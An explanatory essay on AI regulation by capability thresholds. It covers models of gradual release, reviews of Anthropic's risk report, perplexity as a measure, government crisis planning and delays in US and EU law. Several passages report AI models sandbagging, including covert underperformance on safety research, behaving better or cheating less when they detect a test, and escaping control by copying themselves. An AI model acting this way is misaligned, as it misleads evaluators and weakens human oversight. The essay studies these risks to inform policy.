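For example, suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful and that, if it is, each stage of development has a 10% chance of producing an obvious warning. If no warning appears, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 13% after five stages and 8% after ten. A company that accepts any risk below 25% will carry on throughout, with growing confidence, while a regulator that accepts only 5% would want to stop at each of those stages. If the technology is harmful, there is a 35% chance that ten stages will pass without a warning.

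Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this to an argument they quote from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. The absence of a disaster is evidence of safety, but it can be just strong enough to persuade a company to continue while still being too weak to justify continuing. In the model, a little learning can then lead to worse results than none. A hard limit stops the company however confident it has become.

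The limit is also credible, because the regulator never has a reason to abandon the rule halfway. If the company stops early, the regulator can infer that it too would have wanted to stop, and so gains nothing by offering easier terms.

The model does not show where the limit should be. It also includes only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a foreign rival continues after that company stops. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not think preparing for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy, but they defend it for technologies whose harms would be sudden and extreme, because a long period without incident is least informative in those cases.

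Company commitments are looser than this limit because a developer can pass a threshold as soon as it considers its safeguards adequate. They would protect similarly well against weak optimism only if someone outside the company decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

### Tests that understate ability

Tying rules to a model's abilities requires knowing what it can do. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability without writing harder tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement rested partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic.

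A model can also do worse on a test than it is able to, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In January, CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026) summarised AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research on more than 30 systems. Some models could sandbag when prompted to, but AISI had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. But in November, *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cited a report by OpenAI that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

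Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave better than they otherwise would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering this need not change what a model does, but when Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own tests, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them, up from 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

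A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. A related model, Claude Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single artificial task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it held more widely, a regulator who saw only openly labelled tests would underestimate the rate of cheating by a factor of nearly five.

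Developers can partly make up for unreliable tests by watching what models do in real use, often with another AI model as the monitor. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Outside checks on a company's own judgement

Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for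 confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, it becomes less safe as those abilities improve, and the only warning comes from tests that can miss some of them. The conditions of the review were also far from ideal, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

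METR had much better access for its second review, in November, of the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. So almost four months later, even with extensive private data, outside experts could not say for certain whether a model had triggered the rule.

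According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a badly worded threshold. But a developer that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it has committed itself to little, so outsiders should at least be able to see the old wording, the new wording and the reasons for the change.

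One remedy is to reverse the default and require the safeguard unless evaluators can show that the model is *below* the threshold. Under that rule, METR's failure to find an upper bound for Mythos 5 would itself have triggered the safeguard. Developers would have a strong incentive to pay for harder tests, but they would sometimes have to restrict harmless models while waiting for those tests.

### Disputed yardsticks

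Rules that cover several companies need a common measure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. They add that disagreement about where a danger point lies has blocked joint action in climate negotiations.

Policymakers have therefore often used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a former US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶. Computation is easy to count, but as training methods improve, a growing number of capable models fall below a fixed limit.

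In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving limit, except that the companies would set the limits themselves.

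They suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, or 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate its perplexity with little computation, and can use newly written text that the model cannot have memorised.

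Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

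Kaplan's objection is convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, and it also applies to computation, because limiting one ingredient of progress encourages developers to rely on the others. Companies could combine perplexity with direct tests of dangerous abilities. This would be harder to game, but it would bring back the problems of saturated tests and models that recognise when they are being tested. Both firms also have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, which is a good reason for somebody else to choose it.

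### What a government must be able to do

A government also needs the means to act when a threshold is crossed. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed that governments borrow *capability-based planning* from defence. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as shutting down a model running on rented computers. Planners ask which capabilities the government would need across many possible crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely.

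Britain's experience with pandemics shows why this might help. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an annual probability below 1 in 100,000. It could exclude many disputed AI risks simply because people cannot agree on a date or a probability.

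Mengesha and colleagues start with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each, they vary three two-valued features, such as whether the harm was intended, which gives eight combinations. This is meant to prevent the bias of an earlier American exercise, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. For each government ability in each scenario, raters judge whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.

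A government can apply its own priorities to the completed ratings. It might choose abilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or only those that would prevent the worst outcomes. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most such rules. If this result holds, ministers could start building these two abilities before they agree on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios and containing the deployment of a model qualified in 32%.

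In most cases, the raters thought a government could use the ability in time only if it had prepared. Existing agencies could handle parts of a biological attack or cyberattack, but they were much less ready for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities rated had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could ruin the whole response.

These results are preliminary because the team did its own ratings and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, each at most twice. The scenarios also fit a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress, so a sceptic could fairly say that the choice of scenarios still relies on a forecast. Even so, the method produces questions that officials can answer today. A minister should know who would notice if a model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge and what law would let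 that agency order a shutdown.

### Delays in the law

A legislature that wants to rely on thresholds has to allow for the time its laws take to pass and come into effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which would require a way to measure that growth that the industry does not yet have. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

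If Congress passed the draft this month, those measures would start in about June 2028. In those 18 months, an ability that doubles every six months would grow eightfold, and one that doubles every three months would grow 64-fold. In AISI's simulated networks, models went from beating a small, weakly defended network to beating the hardest one in less than eight months. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI could well outperform top experts at virtually everything before most of the draft took effect. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's slower forecast, the delay would do much less damage.

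*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and policing, so the postponement most hurts people whom current tools assess incorrectly. Progress in the most advanced models matters less to the effects of the postponement. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models already apply.

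Narrow rules can take effect sooner. The same amendment banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026) reports that the ban began to apply just over four months after the amendment came into force. Companies can obey such a ban by withdrawing a product, whereas a testing regime needs standards, laboratories and staff.

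*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European experts on AI policy, few of them from industry. They largely agreed that whether a law keeps up with AI will depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. Even a well-chosen threshold would therefore do little good if the regulator had nobody to test whether an AI system had reached it.

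Legislators can shorten the wait by building the capacity to regulate now, as Winter and Bullock recommend, and by passing restrictions that take effect only if a model crosses a set threshold in testing. The regulator could then act within weeks of that result instead of waiting for a new law and then for another 18 months.
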